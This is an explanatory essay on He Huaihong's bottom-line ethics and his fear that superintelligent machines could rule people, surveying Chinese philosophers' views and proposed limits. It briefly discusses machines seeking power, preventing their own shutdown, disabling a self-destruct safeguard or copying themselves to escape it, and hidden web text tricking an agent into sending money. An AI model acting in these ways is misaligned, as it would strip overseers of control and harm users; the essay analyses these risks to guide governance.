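# He Huaihong on the ethics of artificial intelligence and human-machine relations

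## Who is He Huaihong, and what kind of ethics does he bring to AI?

He Huaihong (born 1954) is a Chinese moral philosopher and a professor at Peking University. He argues that ethics should first secure a few minimum duties binding on everyone, and leave higher ideals to each person's choice. This view is called bottom-line ethics in English. He has defended it since the 1990s, mostly with Chinese society in mind. More recently he has turned to technology, especially the human-machine relation, meaning the power that people and intelligent machines have over each other and the duties they owe each other. He fears that machines could surpass people and come to rule them.

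He Huaihong took his doctorate at Renmin University in Beijing and later led the ethics group in Peking University's philosophy department, according to a profile by the University of British Columbia (UBC). He started out as a translator. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He* lists ten major translations from the 1980s, when he worked mainly on Western philosophy. They include two of the most influential works of modern political philosophy, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, which he translated with others, and Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The institute, where he was a fellow in 2019–2020, is a private research organisation with a centre at Peking University.

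Rawls asked which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, or even their own idea of a good life. Nozick answered that individuals have rights which no government may override to make distribution fairer. They disagree sharply about taxes and redistribution, but both separate the question of how people must treat one another from that of what makes a life go well. He Huaihong's ethics depends on the same separation.

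From the 1990s he wrote books of his own. *A Theory of Conscience* is about ethical principles. *Hereditary Society* and *Selection Society* are studies of Chinese social history, the second named after the long period in which China chose its officials by recommendation and later by examination. *Morality, God and Man* is about religious belief in modern society. *Social Ethics in a Changing China* (2015) collects 19 of his essays in English. Its six parts range from the reconstruction of China's social ethics to the country's ethical dialogue with the West, and none has technology in its heading.

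### Minimum duties

He Huaihong defines a minimum, or "bottom-line", duty most plainly in a 2008 newspaper article, *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题* (roughly, "The Fan Meizhong affair and the problem of the moral bottom line"). It is a duty that you must carry out and that others may blame you for neglecting. By contrast, people admire you for a noble act but can more or less forgive you for not doing it. His example is giving your life to save someone else's, which he thinks society should praise but not make compulsory for everyone.

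So we can test whether something belongs to the minimum by asking what follows if a person leaves it undone. Among the duties that pass, he lists the old prohibitions on killing, robbing and cheating. He adds positive duties to let people live, to let them live with dignity, and to let them speak. The minimum also includes giving some help to a person in danger and meeting the basic requirements of one's profession.

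That last item makes the minimum more demanding than it sounds. Fan Meizhong was a schoolteacher who ran out of his classroom ahead of his pupils when an earthquake struck in 2008, and later defended this in writing. He Huaihong thought that an ordinary company employee who ran would have deserved no blame, but that a teacher is responsible for pupils, often minors, and owes them something. Fan did almost nothing for them, not even shouting a warning. Publishing a defence made matters worse, because it presented his personal excuse as a rule for future emergencies.

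He Huaihong took the suddenness of the earthquake into account. People in a collapsing building act on instinct, whereas those on the slowly sinking *Titanic* had some time to think and choose. But he did not blame people's behavior on instinct alone, since what they do without thinking depends on habits formed beforehand. He wrote that people need to practice both moral habits and emergency skills in ordinary times.

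At the Washington launch of the English collection on 6 November 2015, speaking through an interpreter, He Huaihong gave his fullest short account of why such duties should bind people who disagree about how to live. The transcript is the Brookings Institution's *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC* (2015). His argument starts from equality. Traditional China expected officials to behave like sages and expected far less of ordinary people. A society of equals needs a single standard that nearly everybody can meet. Wang Zhengping's *论底线师德*, an essay applying the idea to teachers, quotes a definition of bottom-line ethics that includes the same requirement. The definition uses the philosophers' maxim "ought implies can" to hold that a norm must be feasible for the great majority and not only for a moral elite.

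He Huaihong then separates the good from the right. "The good" covers what people value and live for, such as faith, family, achievement and pleasure, and he doubts that modern people can reach universal agreement about it. "The right" covers which acts are permissible, and there he thinks universal principles are possible. A Christian and a Confucian can both condemn fraud without agreeing on what a human life is for. As evidence, he points out that the same few prohibitions appear in the moral codes of all civilisations, though he allows that even basic norms take a slightly different form in each culture.

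From this he concludes that individuals may aim as high as they like, but society as a whole should put basic obligations first. The reason he gave in Washington was "preventing the worst things from happening". An ethics of perfection, by contrast, starts from the ideal person or the ideal society and judges everyone by how far they fall short. He Huaihong objects to demanding moral perfection of everyone and to neglecting basic obligations while pursuing the ideal.

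He told his Washington audience that young people on a Beijing bus had kept giving up their seats for him, and that he wondered whether they would also help an old person who had fallen in the street. Many people in China do not dare, he said, because some of the elderly fake an injury and then extort money from whoever takes them to hospital. The bystander has a minimum duty to give some help, and the person on the ground has a minimum duty not to cheat. Fraud makes helping so risky that an ordinary duty starts to look heroic. An ethics of perfection would urge the bystander to help regardless, whereas bottom-line ethics gives a reason to tackle the fraud first, so that helping is again something one can fairly expect of anyone.

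Cheng Li, the Brookings scholar who chaired the event, wondered whether a "minimum" just lowers the standard, perhaps so far that corrupt officials could meet it. He Huaihong replied that reform should start with the political class, and that institutions built on principles of justice would do more good than sacking individuals, but this did not really answer the question. The 2008 article has a better answer. If professional duties are part of the minimum, an official's minimum is much more demanding than a private citizen's, just as a teacher's was in the earthquake.

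Deciding what counts as common ground is a harder problem. Every major moral code forbids murder and theft, but equal dialogue, which he also includes in the minimum, has not been so widely accepted. By his own account, China lived for more than two thousand years under a hierarchy that set different standards for different people. He also says that a society should settle the full content of its minimum through discussion that is as broad and equal as possible, but someone who rejects equal discussion has little reason to accept its outcome. In his defense, I think this problem is limited, because the prohibitions on killing, robbing and cheating do not depend on such discussion.

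In the same discussion, Stapleton Roy, a former American ambassador, said that Chinese dynasties had kept sliding back into corruption and that traditional Chinese political philosophy had no concept of checks and balances on power. Roy asked how China could introduce them. He Huaihong agreed that the tradition had relied on the personal virtue of officials and built no checks into the system, least of all on the emperor, and he proposed the rule of law as the remedy. His argument is about human rulers, but it could also apply to any other party with overwhelming power, since good character is a poor substitute for limits on what that party can do.

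### From social ethics to AI

The last theme of the Washington talk leads some way towards AI, though the talk doesn't discuss it. He Huaihong argued that countries should strive for what lasts rather than for top speed. He said that civilisation is only some ten or twelve thousand years old, whereas dinosaurs, once the mightiest creatures on earth, lived for over 100 million years. He asked whether humans, now the wisest and most powerful creatures, would last as long. Someone who thinks on that timescale, and whose ethics aims first to prevent the worst, will sooner or later take up the possibility that humans could be displaced or become extinct.

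The occasion was a series of dialogues and workshops between Chinese philosophers and AI scientists, which the Berggruen Institute's China Center held from late 2017. The institute's press release *Intelligence and Wisdom* describes the series. The organisers asked what is essential to human beings and how it is changing. They also asked what ethical framework, if any, should regulate relations between humans and machines, and which values, if any, AI should learn. Their last question was what this meant for Chinese philosophy.

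The Berggruen Institute's report *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes one such meeting, a workshop held at Peking University late one March. Sixteen scholars gave talks, and the AI scientists answered questions from the philosophers. Participants worried about biased algorithms, cyberattacks and the dominance of great powers in AI. The scientists thought digital ethics was the most urgent task. According to the report, AI could not threaten human existence for the time being, though its spread into daily life would blur the boundary between people and machines. This judgement was about the systems of the late 2010s and left open what stronger ones might do.

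The meetings led to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a Chinese book of more than 300 pages with chapters by 17 contributors, which CITIC Press published in March 2020. The contributors drew on Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism and Western philosophy, and even their chapter titles differ widely in mood. Zhao Tingyang called unlimited technological progress a dangerous gamble, while Zeng Yi wrote about building a harmonious society of humans and AI. Song Bing, the editor, wrote in her introduction that many of the philosophers feared for human autonomy and the meaning of human life, and that the Confucians seemed the most alarmed. She also found a calmer strand of thought that does not put humans at the centre of the world and accepts change and uncertainty more easily.

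He Huaihong's chapter is titled "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age". The Axial Age is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BC, when Confucius, the Buddha, the Hebrew prophets and the early Greek philosophers taught.

Chinese work on AI ethics was growing quickly in those years. Hou Naizhen's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022) surveys it from July 2017, when the government published its plan for a new generation of AI, to January 2021. One of the main debates was whether AI can be a subject, an agent in its own right and not just an instrument. Hou divides this debate into work on whether present systems already qualify and work on future systems that might, including the dangers they would bring. He Huaihong's fear of machine rule belongs in the second group.

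Later in 2020 he published a paper on gene editing, *Ethical Motivations and Prevention of Negative Consequences in Genetic Engineering*, in which he called for ethics to examine motives and foreseeable consequences before a technology is in use. This is a small shift from the Fan Meizhong article, where he warned against guessing at people's motives when condemning one man after the fact. The 2020 paper is about the kinds of motive that drive a whole technology. *Slippery Slope Argument*, by the Chinese scholars Zhou and Mao, combines bottom-line ethics with prevention, making the first the aim of governing gene editing and the prevention of risk its central requirement. In May 2023, half a year after the release of ChatGPT, He Huaihong was on the programme of a bioethics symposium at Hong Kong Baptist University (2023) with a talk about epidemic control that dealt with nature, human nature,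 technology and power.

### Singularity and superintelligence

Readers need two terms to follow his argument about machines. Superintelligence means an AI that exceeds people in practically every intellectual ability. Even a very strong chess program is not superintelligent, because it is better than people only at chess. The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and people can no longer direct its growth.

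The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the singularity its well-known form in a 1983 magazine piece, which the essay *AI and the doomsday scenario* quotes. Vinge expected humans to create intelligences greater than their own, after which the world would "pass far beyond our understanding". Vinge compared this to the centre of a black hole, into which nobody can see. In 1983 Vinge expected it to happen within a hundred years, but ten years later he expected it within thirty, by 2023.

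Superintelligence is a kind of system and the singularity is an event, though people often use the words interchangeably. A superintelligence that stayed under human direction would not amount to a singularity in the sense given here. Much of He Huaihong's worry is about whether such direction could last.

People also disagree about how superintelligence would come about. In a common picture, AI progresses continuously from narrow systems that do one task, to general ones that match the human range, to superintelligence. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* (2025) that this progression has several breaks, including the change from a tool into an agent. The rules people already have for using tools may only need tightening if superintelligence is just a better tool, but if Yang is right about this break, they were made for a different kind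 of thing.

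## Why does He Huaihong think machines could come to rule people?

He Huaihong approaches the question by comparing three kinds of relations, which he names in the title of his essay *人物、人际与人机关系* (roughly, "Relations between people and things, among people, and between people and machines"). The first term, *renwu* (人物), normally means a person or a character in a story, but next to the other two it makes sense only as "people and things". The other two are both romanized as *renji*, but the second character means "between" in 人际 and "machine" in 人机.

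The comparison suggests a reason for his fear. People rule things largely because people are more intelligent. A machine that became more intelligent than people would take away that advantage, and in the human-thing relation only the goodwill of the more intelligent side protects the other. What follows is a reconstruction of this reasoning from the comparison and his remarks elsewhere about power, not a paraphrase of the essay.

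### A horse, a neighbour and a software agent

A horse can weigh half a tonne and could easily kill its rider, yet people breed, fence in, ride and sell horses. People manage this because they plan further ahead than a horse can and pass on what they learn. The example is not He Huaihong's, but he drew a similar contrast between might and wisdom in his Washington remark about dinosaurs and humans.

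People hold power over the horse, and any duties run from people to the horse, since a horse cannot understand an obligation. People have long disputed how much they owe it. Buddhism teaches the equality of all sentient beings, as Song points out in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, while the Confucian and Daoist traditions teach people to live by the laws of nature and not plunder it.

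The difference in intelligence between any two people is tiny compared with the difference between a person and a horse. Even the cleverest person sleeps, falls ill and needs other people's work. Power among people therefore depends less on intelligence than on office, wealth, force and the willingness of others to obey. People also have duties to one another, and the minimum duties of bottom-line ethics are the same for everyone. A brilliant person has no right to cheat their neighbours or run their households.

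Suppose you let a software agent use your email and bank account to make purchases. You own it and can switch it off, so formally it belongs in the same category as the horse. But it also writes to your neighbour in your name and makes choices you never see. After a year, you may be approving its decisions because checking them would take too long. You would still have legal power over the agent, but it would be making more and more of the decisions.

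People may not know how to classify such a thing. Chen Xiaoping, who chairs the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, has described experiments with Jiajia, a conversational robot developed at the University of Science and Technology of China. Hou reports that participants clearly felt Jiajia was neither a person nor a thing. Chen thought a third kind of being might be emerging, but the experiments are evidence only of how people experience a robot, not of what it is.

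Chinese scholars also disagree about whether a machine can have duties. In Hou's survey, Duan Weiwen calls present AI a "pseudo-subject" because it imitates the functions of an agent but has no self-awareness or free will. Dai Yibin thinks robots cannot have duties, but people might have duties to some of them, such as a care robot that has learned language and looks after an old person. Wu Tongli would count an AI as a moral subject if it can judge a situation independently and adjust its own rules.

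If Duan and Dai are right, the human-machine relation combines two features that people have so far met only separately. A machine could have as much influence over you as a powerful neighbour, or far more, but have no more obligation to you than a horse does.

### The argument step by step

The conclusion below is He Huaihong's fear. The premises and their wording are a reconstruction.

1. People rule animals and other things because people are more intelligent, not because they are stronger.
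2. Machines began as things, and people rule them on the same ground.
3. Machines could become much more intelligent than people.
4. People would then lose the ground on which they rule machines.
5. People control things far better than they control themselves, so they may build such machines anyway.
6. Therefore machines could come to rule people.

He Huaihong's argument depends mostly on the idea that rule follows intelligence. But people could lose the basis for their rule without coming under the rule of machines. A farmer who becomes too frail to manage a horse does not come under the horse's control. People rule horses because they want transport and work from them. Similarly, a machine would need a reason to rule people, or people would have to hand it the power themselves. Without a premise of that kind, the argument shows that human rule would be insecure, but not what would replace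 it.

The claim that people rule things because of their intelligence is also too simple. People master horses with ropes, fences and the help of other people, and even a very intelligent person will not catch a wild horse alone and on foot. Intelligence may not be a single thing, either. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an article on Chinese AI legislation, splits the Chinese word for intelligence, *zhineng*, into *neng*, the capacity to do things, and *zhi*, which is closer to understanding. It argues that technology tends to separate abilities that are interwoven in people and strengthen them one by one. A machine developed in this way could far surpass people at many tasks and still lack the combination of abilities that gave people power over other animals.

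However, He Huaihong's conclusion is only that machines *could* rule, which is much easier to support. It requires only that some machine, not every intelligent one, might seek power, or that people might give power away, with nothing reliable to prevent either. An ethics that aims first to prevent the worst can start from such a possibility. But how much people should give up to avoid it depends on how likely it is, which the argument doesn't help us estimate.

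### Can machines surpass people?

Song reports that many Chinese philosophers "are simply not convinced" that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. If they are right, the argument fails at its third premise.

By late 2026 that doubt had become hard to defend, at least in particular fields. Han Shuifa, who like He Huaihong is a philosopher at Peking University, gives an early example in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019, roughly "Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"). The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules, taught itself by playing, and became stronger than the best human players. AI has since moved well beyond board games, to writing software and proving theorems. So machines can outdo people at demanding intellectual work without being superintelligent. But AlphaGo Zero's skill gave it no authority over anyone, and its developers decided what it played.

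Han grants that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even exterminate people, but objects that pessimists assume machine ability will rise while human ability stays fixed. Han argues that every advance in AI so far has come from human creative work, so these advances are evidence that people are becoming more capable. If people stopped becoming more capable, he argues, AI would stay at its present level and threaten nobody.

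To support this, Han imagines that some of the first anatomically modern humans had resisted cooked food because it would change their bodies and brains and make some people cleverer than others. He imagines that they had also rejected houses and clothes, for fear of losing their culture and their idea of beauty. If they had succeeded, nobody today could discuss such questions. Han thinks that people who now want to freeze human nature make the same mistake. He expects gene editing, implants and direct links between brains and computers to extend human abilities, perhaps enough to let people acquire a skill such as calculation without training.

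He Huaihong could reply that Han's inference holds only while machines need people to improve them. If AI systems did most of that work, machines could keep getting more capable while people did not. Brain implants might narrow the gap, but they would also give machines, or whoever controls them, a way into the brain. Han warns that an implant might contain a back door or a harmful program. He also concedes that machines able to copy themselves could probably rewrite any moral rules people had given them.

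Han thinks the strongest reason for confidence is that people have always decided the direction of AI's development. That has been true so far, but He Huaihong worries that it could stop being true. I think Han is right that human ability is not fixed, but he does not show that it will rise fast enough.

### From greater ability to rule

According to Hou, Chen Xiaoping said in 2019 that the prediction that machines would rule people did not come from AI experts and that no firm evidence supported it. He thought machine rule was impossible in the short term, but said that people must face the risk in the long term and should study it scientifically instead of guessing.

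His point about experts is out of date. In 2023 leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. A warning from experts is still not firm evidence, so Chen is still right to call for research. He Huaihong could agree and add that people can't wait for conclusive proof, because once machines ruled, it might be too late to act.

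Yuan Wei objects on Marxist grounds to seeing machines themselves as the potential rulers. *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from how people apply it, which depends in the end on how a society organises production. The main concern would then be the owner of software agents, who might use thousands of them to dominate other people. This is a serious danger even if machines have no aims of their own. But Yuan's account fits best while somebody directs the machines. It explains less if Yang is right that the change from tool to agent is a real break, and machines begin to act in ways that no owner chose.

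Peng Guoxiang questions the attitude behind the fear. In a 2020 article that Hou summarises, Peng starts from an old Chinese idea that all things form one body, so that human life is connected to everything else. He argues that people who assume AI must be a controlled instrument for human use will see a conscious AI as a threat and rule out living alongside it from the start. Peng would treat an AI with consciousness and feelings as a human-like creature, which might then become a friend.

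Peng claims only that AI need not be a threat, which does not rule out that it could be one. His suggestion also does not reduce the difference in power between people and machines. A friend who can overrule you in everything is still a ruler, and you depend on that ruler staying kind. He Huaihong made much the same criticism of imperial China's reliance on the emperor's virtue.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun, two philosophers at Xiamen University, argue in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* that people and AI could live together in a harmonious society of several kinds of intelligence. They look for a firmer basis for this than goodwill in evolutionary theory and in game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Han adds that artificial agents could hardly secure everything they need alone, so they would have to cooperate.

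But machines could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Neighbours get along partly because each can help or harm the other, and a very large gap in ability would weaken that incentive. People also rule horses, though the two have lived together for thousands of years in a stable arrangement that benefits both in some ways.

In her essay, Song places views like Peng's in a wider tradition. She thinks Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why people in China have panicked less than people in the West about AI as a threat to human existence. None of the three puts humans at the top of the universe. Daoist teaching includes many immortals, so a digital being could be just one more kind of super-being. People have also always lived with creatures that surpass them in some respect. Song also credits the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, an ancient classic in which constant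 change is the normal state of the world.

This explains why some people are calm but doesn't show that they are right to be. People can stop believing that humans are the summit of creation and still object to being ruled. A Daoist who believes in immortals, for example, might object to taking orders from one. The tradition doesn't support a hands-off approach to AI either. Song notes that AI is not a "natural" development, and that many Chinese philosophers therefore want to guide it, and sometimes suppress it, out of respect for natural ways of life.

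Unlike Peng, who would admit some machines to the moral community, Li Jianhua would exclude them all. In *Ethical Reflection on Human-Machine Relationship in the Age of Intelligence*, Li (2024) argues that human relations, ethical laws and ethical order belong only to people, so even a super AI would not overturn the human ethical world. Li accepts that robots can take part in social life through the programs people give them, but argues that people bear full responsibility for AI because robots lack self-awareness and cannot explain what they do.

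Li's argument is about who can owe duties and take blame, while He Huaihong's fear is about power. Something outside the ethical order can still harm people, as an earthquake does when it destroys a school. If Li is right, machine rule would be worse than rule by a human tyrant in one way, because nobody could hold the ruler to any duty. People might keep their ethical ideas under such a ruler but lose the power to act on them. For example, one of He Huaihong's minimum duties is to let people speak, and people who no longer control the means of communication cannot guarantee that to one another.

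### Self-control and the Axial Age

The argument also requires people to build machines that they have reason to fear. They may do so because no single person decides. Researchers, companies and governments each have reasons to continue, and any of them may expect the others to go on if they stop. The Berggruen Institute's report on the Peking University workshop links the fear of AI to the speed of its development, and allows that this development may be inevitable. Song writes that many Chinese philosophers think people themselves may be the core of the problem. The three traditions she discusses all stress self-restraint and constant self-examination, and hold that a good society begins with individuals who work on their own character.

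Those traditions owe much to the Axial Age, the period He Huaihong invokes in the title of his 2020 chapter, "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age". Jaspers set out the idea in a 1949 book, dating the age to between about 800 and 200 BC. Yves Vendé, in *Axial Age, China and the Meaning of Transcendence*, says that the book set off a lively debate in China after a translation appeared in 1989. The idea mattered there because it implied that people everywhere can achieve transcendence, or reach beyond the world as they find it. Vendé also warns that, because Jaspers was writing in a Western setting, the term can lead scholars to read foreign ideas into Chinese tradition.

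Writers still compare the present to the Axial Age. In Noema's *What Might The Next Axial Age Look Like?* (2026), the scientist Stuart Kauffman describes humans as "co-creators" in the evolution of the biosphere, not as beings above it. Kauffman is thinking of a new Axial Age, while He Huaihong's title refers to going back to the old one. That could mean recovering the self-restraint that the ancient teachers valued, or asking again, as they did, what a human being is. English readers cannot use the Springer edition of the book to find out which he meant, because the contents listed in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book* include Zhao Tingyang's chapter on technology as a gamble but not He Huaihong's.

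## What limits would He Huaihong set, and would they work?

In his 2020 paper on genetic engineering, He Huaihong argues that society cannot rely on scientists' self-discipline alone to prevent the risks of gene editing, and he calls for stronger supervision by government and society, including through law. He offers the same method for any fast-developing technology whose consequences are hard to foresee. The limits on AI discussed below are inferred from that method, not quoted from his writings on machines.

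### Acting in advance

Moral judgment usually comes after the act, as it did when He Huaihong wrote about the teacher who ran out of his classroom. He thinks this is too late for new technologies. He wants modern ethics to be preventive, a quality he calls *tiqianxing* (提前性), roughly "being ahead of time". This requires tracing motives and predicting consequences.

Tracing motives means asking what people want from a technology before it is in use. This matters because some aims have no natural stopping point. Parents who want the best possible child can always try for a better one, whereas those who want to spare a child a fatal disease can stop once medicine has done that. He Huaihong warns that ideal aims, especially perfectionist ones, may not turn out well. His warning resembles the objection in bottom-line ethics to demanding moral perfection of people.

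He Huaihong also worries about ordinary mixed motives, especially in experiments on human reproductive cells. An example from outside his paper is the biophysicist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born after he edited their genes as embryos. He Jiankui said he wanted to protect them from HIV, but being the first to do this could also make him famous. A Chinese court sent him to prison in 2019, but by then nobody could undo the edits.

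Prevention doesn't require a full forecast, so the demand for prediction need not contradict He Huaihong's starting point, which is that the consequences of some technologies are hard to predict. It may be enough to identify outcomes so bad, and so hard to reverse, that people should rule them out even if nobody can say how likely they are. Chinese policy contains a similar idea. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro, 2026) describes a 2022 position paper in which China's foreign ministry urged governments to pay particular attention to possible worst-case scenarios.

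China's official ethical norms for AI, issued in 2021, rely more on trust in developers than He Huaihong does. According to Di Toro, they call for "self-reflection and self-discipline" throughout a system's life. Two years later, the science ministry and other departments issued trial measures for reviewing the ethics of research. According to Xinmin Weekly (2025), these require a prudent approach to uncertainty and to the risks of applying a technology. Such a review is closer to what He asks for, provided the reviewers can stop a project.

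### From embryos to machines

Much of the case for acting early carries over to AI. A change to reproductive cells passes to later generations, and people might likewise be unable to take back power from a superintelligence. The motives for building AI are also mixed, and include profit, national strength, curiosity and the wish to cure diseases.

AI differs from gene editing in two important ways. First, a law on gene editing can name the act it forbids, such as starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A law on AI has no comparable act to name, because the same general system may help one person find a flaw in a program to repair it and another to break in. Second, developers can test an AI thousands of times before releasing it, whereas nobody is allowed to create children as an experiment. Efforts to prevent harm from AI can therefore draw on much more evidence, though tests cover only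 the situations that somebody thought of.

Tracing motives may also be less useful for AI than for gene editing. An edited gene has no aims, so the only motives to examine are human. If machines begin to act in ways that no owner chose, we can predict little about their behavior from their makers' good intentions.

Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, philosophers at Dalian University of Technology, propose a partial remedy for this. In *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (roughly, "The 'possible' and the 'ought' in AI development"), they argue that people should not do everything that science makes possible. They want an assessment before each decision, then periodic reviews and governance that changes with the technology. One of their tests is whether people still have a use. A single check before release could easily miss the loss of that use, because it may happen only after years of handing over tasks.

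### A general-purpose agent

Suppose a company is about to sell a general-purpose agent like those available in 2026. It can read its owner's email, browse the web, write and run programs, and pay for things. The company wants revenue and the buyer wants to save time, so neither has a perfectionist aim. But the company earns more when owners delegate more to the agent, so it has a reason to make the agent ask for permission as rarely as possible.

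One foreseeable consequence is that hidden text on a web page could trick the agent into sending money to a criminal. In China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering points to a deeper weakness. He says large models mainly calculate the most probable output and lack genuine perception. If he is right, an agent may act on a false picture, so a person should confirm any action that is hard to undo.

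A law could require the owner's confirmation before an agent makes a large payment, deletes records or signs a contract. Banks could enforce the rule on payments by refusing any that the owner had not confirmed. The law would also have to divide the blame when something went wrong. In Hou's survey, Duan Weiwen suggests separating responsibility for designing an artificial agent from responsibility for controlling it. The company would then be responsible if its agent followed instructions in hidden text, while the owner would be responsible for telling an agent to cheat a neighbour.

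These rules restrict what the agent can access but not its abilities. In 2016, Du Yanyong proposed restricting both. Hou reports that Du would build ethics into AI products, limit the areas in which people may use them, and limit their level of intelligence. Du proposed this because he thinks AI will bring unforeseeable risks even if machines never overtake people.

Access rules are the easiest part of Du's proposal to apply, but they get less reliable as an AI becomes more capable. An agent that is good at finding flaws in software might get past the bank's check. People would then need to limit its abilities or have good reason to trust its values.

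### Limiting abilities or instilling values

The best argument for limiting machines' abilities first is that it lets people survive their mistakes. If a weak machine turns out to have bad values, its developers can retrain it or switch it off, but a much more capable machine might prevent them. A rule limiting what machines can do would give people time to find out whether their methods of teaching values work.

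Wang Tian'en doubts that such limits will work. In a 2020 article that Hou summarises, Wang argues that it is hard, in theory and in practice, to build moral rules into AI or to implant human values in it. People disagree about which values they should hold themselves, so choosing values for a machine is even harder.

Bottom-line ethics could make it easier to choose a machine's values. A developer does not need a complete theory of the good life to train a machine not to kill, rob or cheat, and He Huaihong thinks these prohibitions appear in the moral codes of all civilisations. The developer must still make sure that the machine follows them in situations nobody foresaw.

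Even short rules can go wrong. Hou sets out three rules for robots that the philosopher JeeLoo Liu drew from Confucian virtues. A robot should first of all fulfil its assigned role. It should avoid doing what people would most dislike if it has another option. It should also help people improve morally and refuse to help with evil. Liu tested the rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A robot driver would divert the tram because that is its job, but a robot bystander would do nothing.

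Fang Xudong objects that putting a robot's role first could make it indifferent to morality. Fang contrasts this indifference with the view of the ancient Confucian thinker Mencius that anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well will feel alarm and pity. A robot gardener with no rescue duties might let the child fall. That would violate He Huaihong's minimum morality, which includes some help for a person in danger, so a list of prohibitions is not enough even for a minimum morality. But a machine that may step outside its role to help must judge for itself when to do so, and Liu wanted to deny machines that freedom.

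In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says he expects a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail for superintelligence. In this method, people compare a system's answers, and the system is then adjusted towards the ones they prefer. A likely reason it would fail is that people may not be able to judge answers far beyond their understanding.

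Zeng hopes instead that a superintelligence might develop empathy and altruism. In He Huaihong's terms this looks like a perfectionist aim, since it depends on creating a very good being of a kind nobody has seen. But Zeng puts safety first and opposes lowering safeguards to make a model more capable. A developer who followed that advice would have to stop if they could not confirm the altruism.

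Wang's own proposal is riskier. He thinks a future super AI could help to solve the problem of values. Less capable systems might well help researchers study the problem. But if the solution has to come from a superintelligence, people must build the dangerous machine before they know how to make it safe, which is the opposite of the order preventive ethics requires.

Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who thinks the step from tool to agent is a real break, told Xinmin Weekly in March 2025 that humanoid robots should have firm values built into their basic settings, but that people should not limit the robots' capacity to evolve. He also wanted to allow them some unsupervised learning, in which a system finds patterns without people labelling the examples. Yang sees such robots as potential "others" and not merely as tools. But a robot that keeps changing may drift from its original values,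 so his proposal works only if those values survive every later change.

### Self-destruction and contracts

Zhao Tingyang, who called unlimited technological progress a gamble, would build a limit into the AI system itself. According to Ding's *The Bostrom of China?*, Zhao proposes a kind of bomb that destroys the system if it tries to modify its own programming. This would stop the system from making itself more capable without reducing the capabilities its makers gave it.

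The idea is attractive because it does not require agreement about values. But AI systems now write software, and one could help write its successor without changing its own program, so it would not trigger the bomb. A machine able to find the bomb might also disable it, or copy itself to a computer without one. The bomb could still be useful as one safeguard among several, especially if people outside the system could set it off.

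Zhao does not rely on this safety device alone. He also wants energy to be so abundant that people and superintelligence need not compete for it, which would remove one cause of conflict. And he wants a new world politics based on *tianxia*, "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea that he has developed into a political theory. This would address the problem that a safety device does not protect anyone from a country that leaves it out.

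*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, a Fudan University report by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), proposes ethical contracts between people and robots. Software would detect moral conflicts as they arise, suspend the disputed action and refer it to people. It would use a four-valued logic, which in its usual form lets a statement count as true, false, both or neither. If one rule required a care robot to respect a patient's privacy and another required it to call the family, the system could record the conflict and wait for a person to decide.

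This suits the care robot, provided the patient can wait, but it is much less convincing for a superintelligence. Yang and colleagues themselves note that a state that makes a contract only out of necessity may withdraw once it becomes powerful enough. They want a "positive" contract with a better foundation than necessity, but people would still need a way to hold a far more powerful partner to it. Li, who reserves ethical relations for human beings, would presumably say that a robot cannot be a party to such a contract.

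### Competition

A limit on AI capability can work only if it binds rivals who would gain from breaking it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described China's leaders as acutely concerned about falling further behind the United States in advanced AI. If each country most wants to be the only one with superintelligence, each will build it whatever the other does.

If governments shared He Huaihong's fear that a superintelligence would rule even its makers, they would have no reason to want one first. Each would prefer that nobody build one, and would mainly need assurance that its rival was not doing so in secret. Inspections could provide some of that assurance, but they would not persuade a government that still expected to win to accept a limit. The prospects for a limit therefore depend partly on whether governments believe the danger is real. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment found scientists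 divided on how likely it was.

Zeng told China Daily that one country might create the first superintelligence without international cooperation, but that making it safe for everyone would require cooperation. He calls for an effective international institution and thinks the countries with the most advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. Their agreement to a limit would be the most valuable, but also the hardest to get because they would give up the most.

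Companies have the same problem. AI laboratories could agree on a series of limits, and each laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing the next one. This would give cautious companies some protection against being undercut. But without a law, the agreement would still be collective self-discipline, and a company that didn't join could gain an advantage.

### The benefits forgone

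Chen Xiaoping opposes slowing the industry down. In Hou's account, he argues that new industries always bring problems at first and that only further development can remove them, so delay postpones the solutions. The argument is plausible for faults that developers can correct after seeing them, such as unfair or unreliable software, but it fails for a loss of control that leaves nobody able to correct it.

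A strict limit would also do harm, though, even by the standards of bottom-line ethics. If a more capable system would have found a treatment for a fatal disease, people will die because of the delay. He Huaihong's minimum includes letting people live and helping those in danger, so he could not dismiss these deaths as a loss of convenience. Anyone defending the limit would have to argue that it prevents something worse.

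Fang also thinks a limit could defeat its own purpose. According to Hou, Fang argues that if AI must never act on its own judgment, people would have to keep its intelligence so low that it would be a mere machine. This argument counts against a very low limit, but not against one set just below the abilities that threaten human control.

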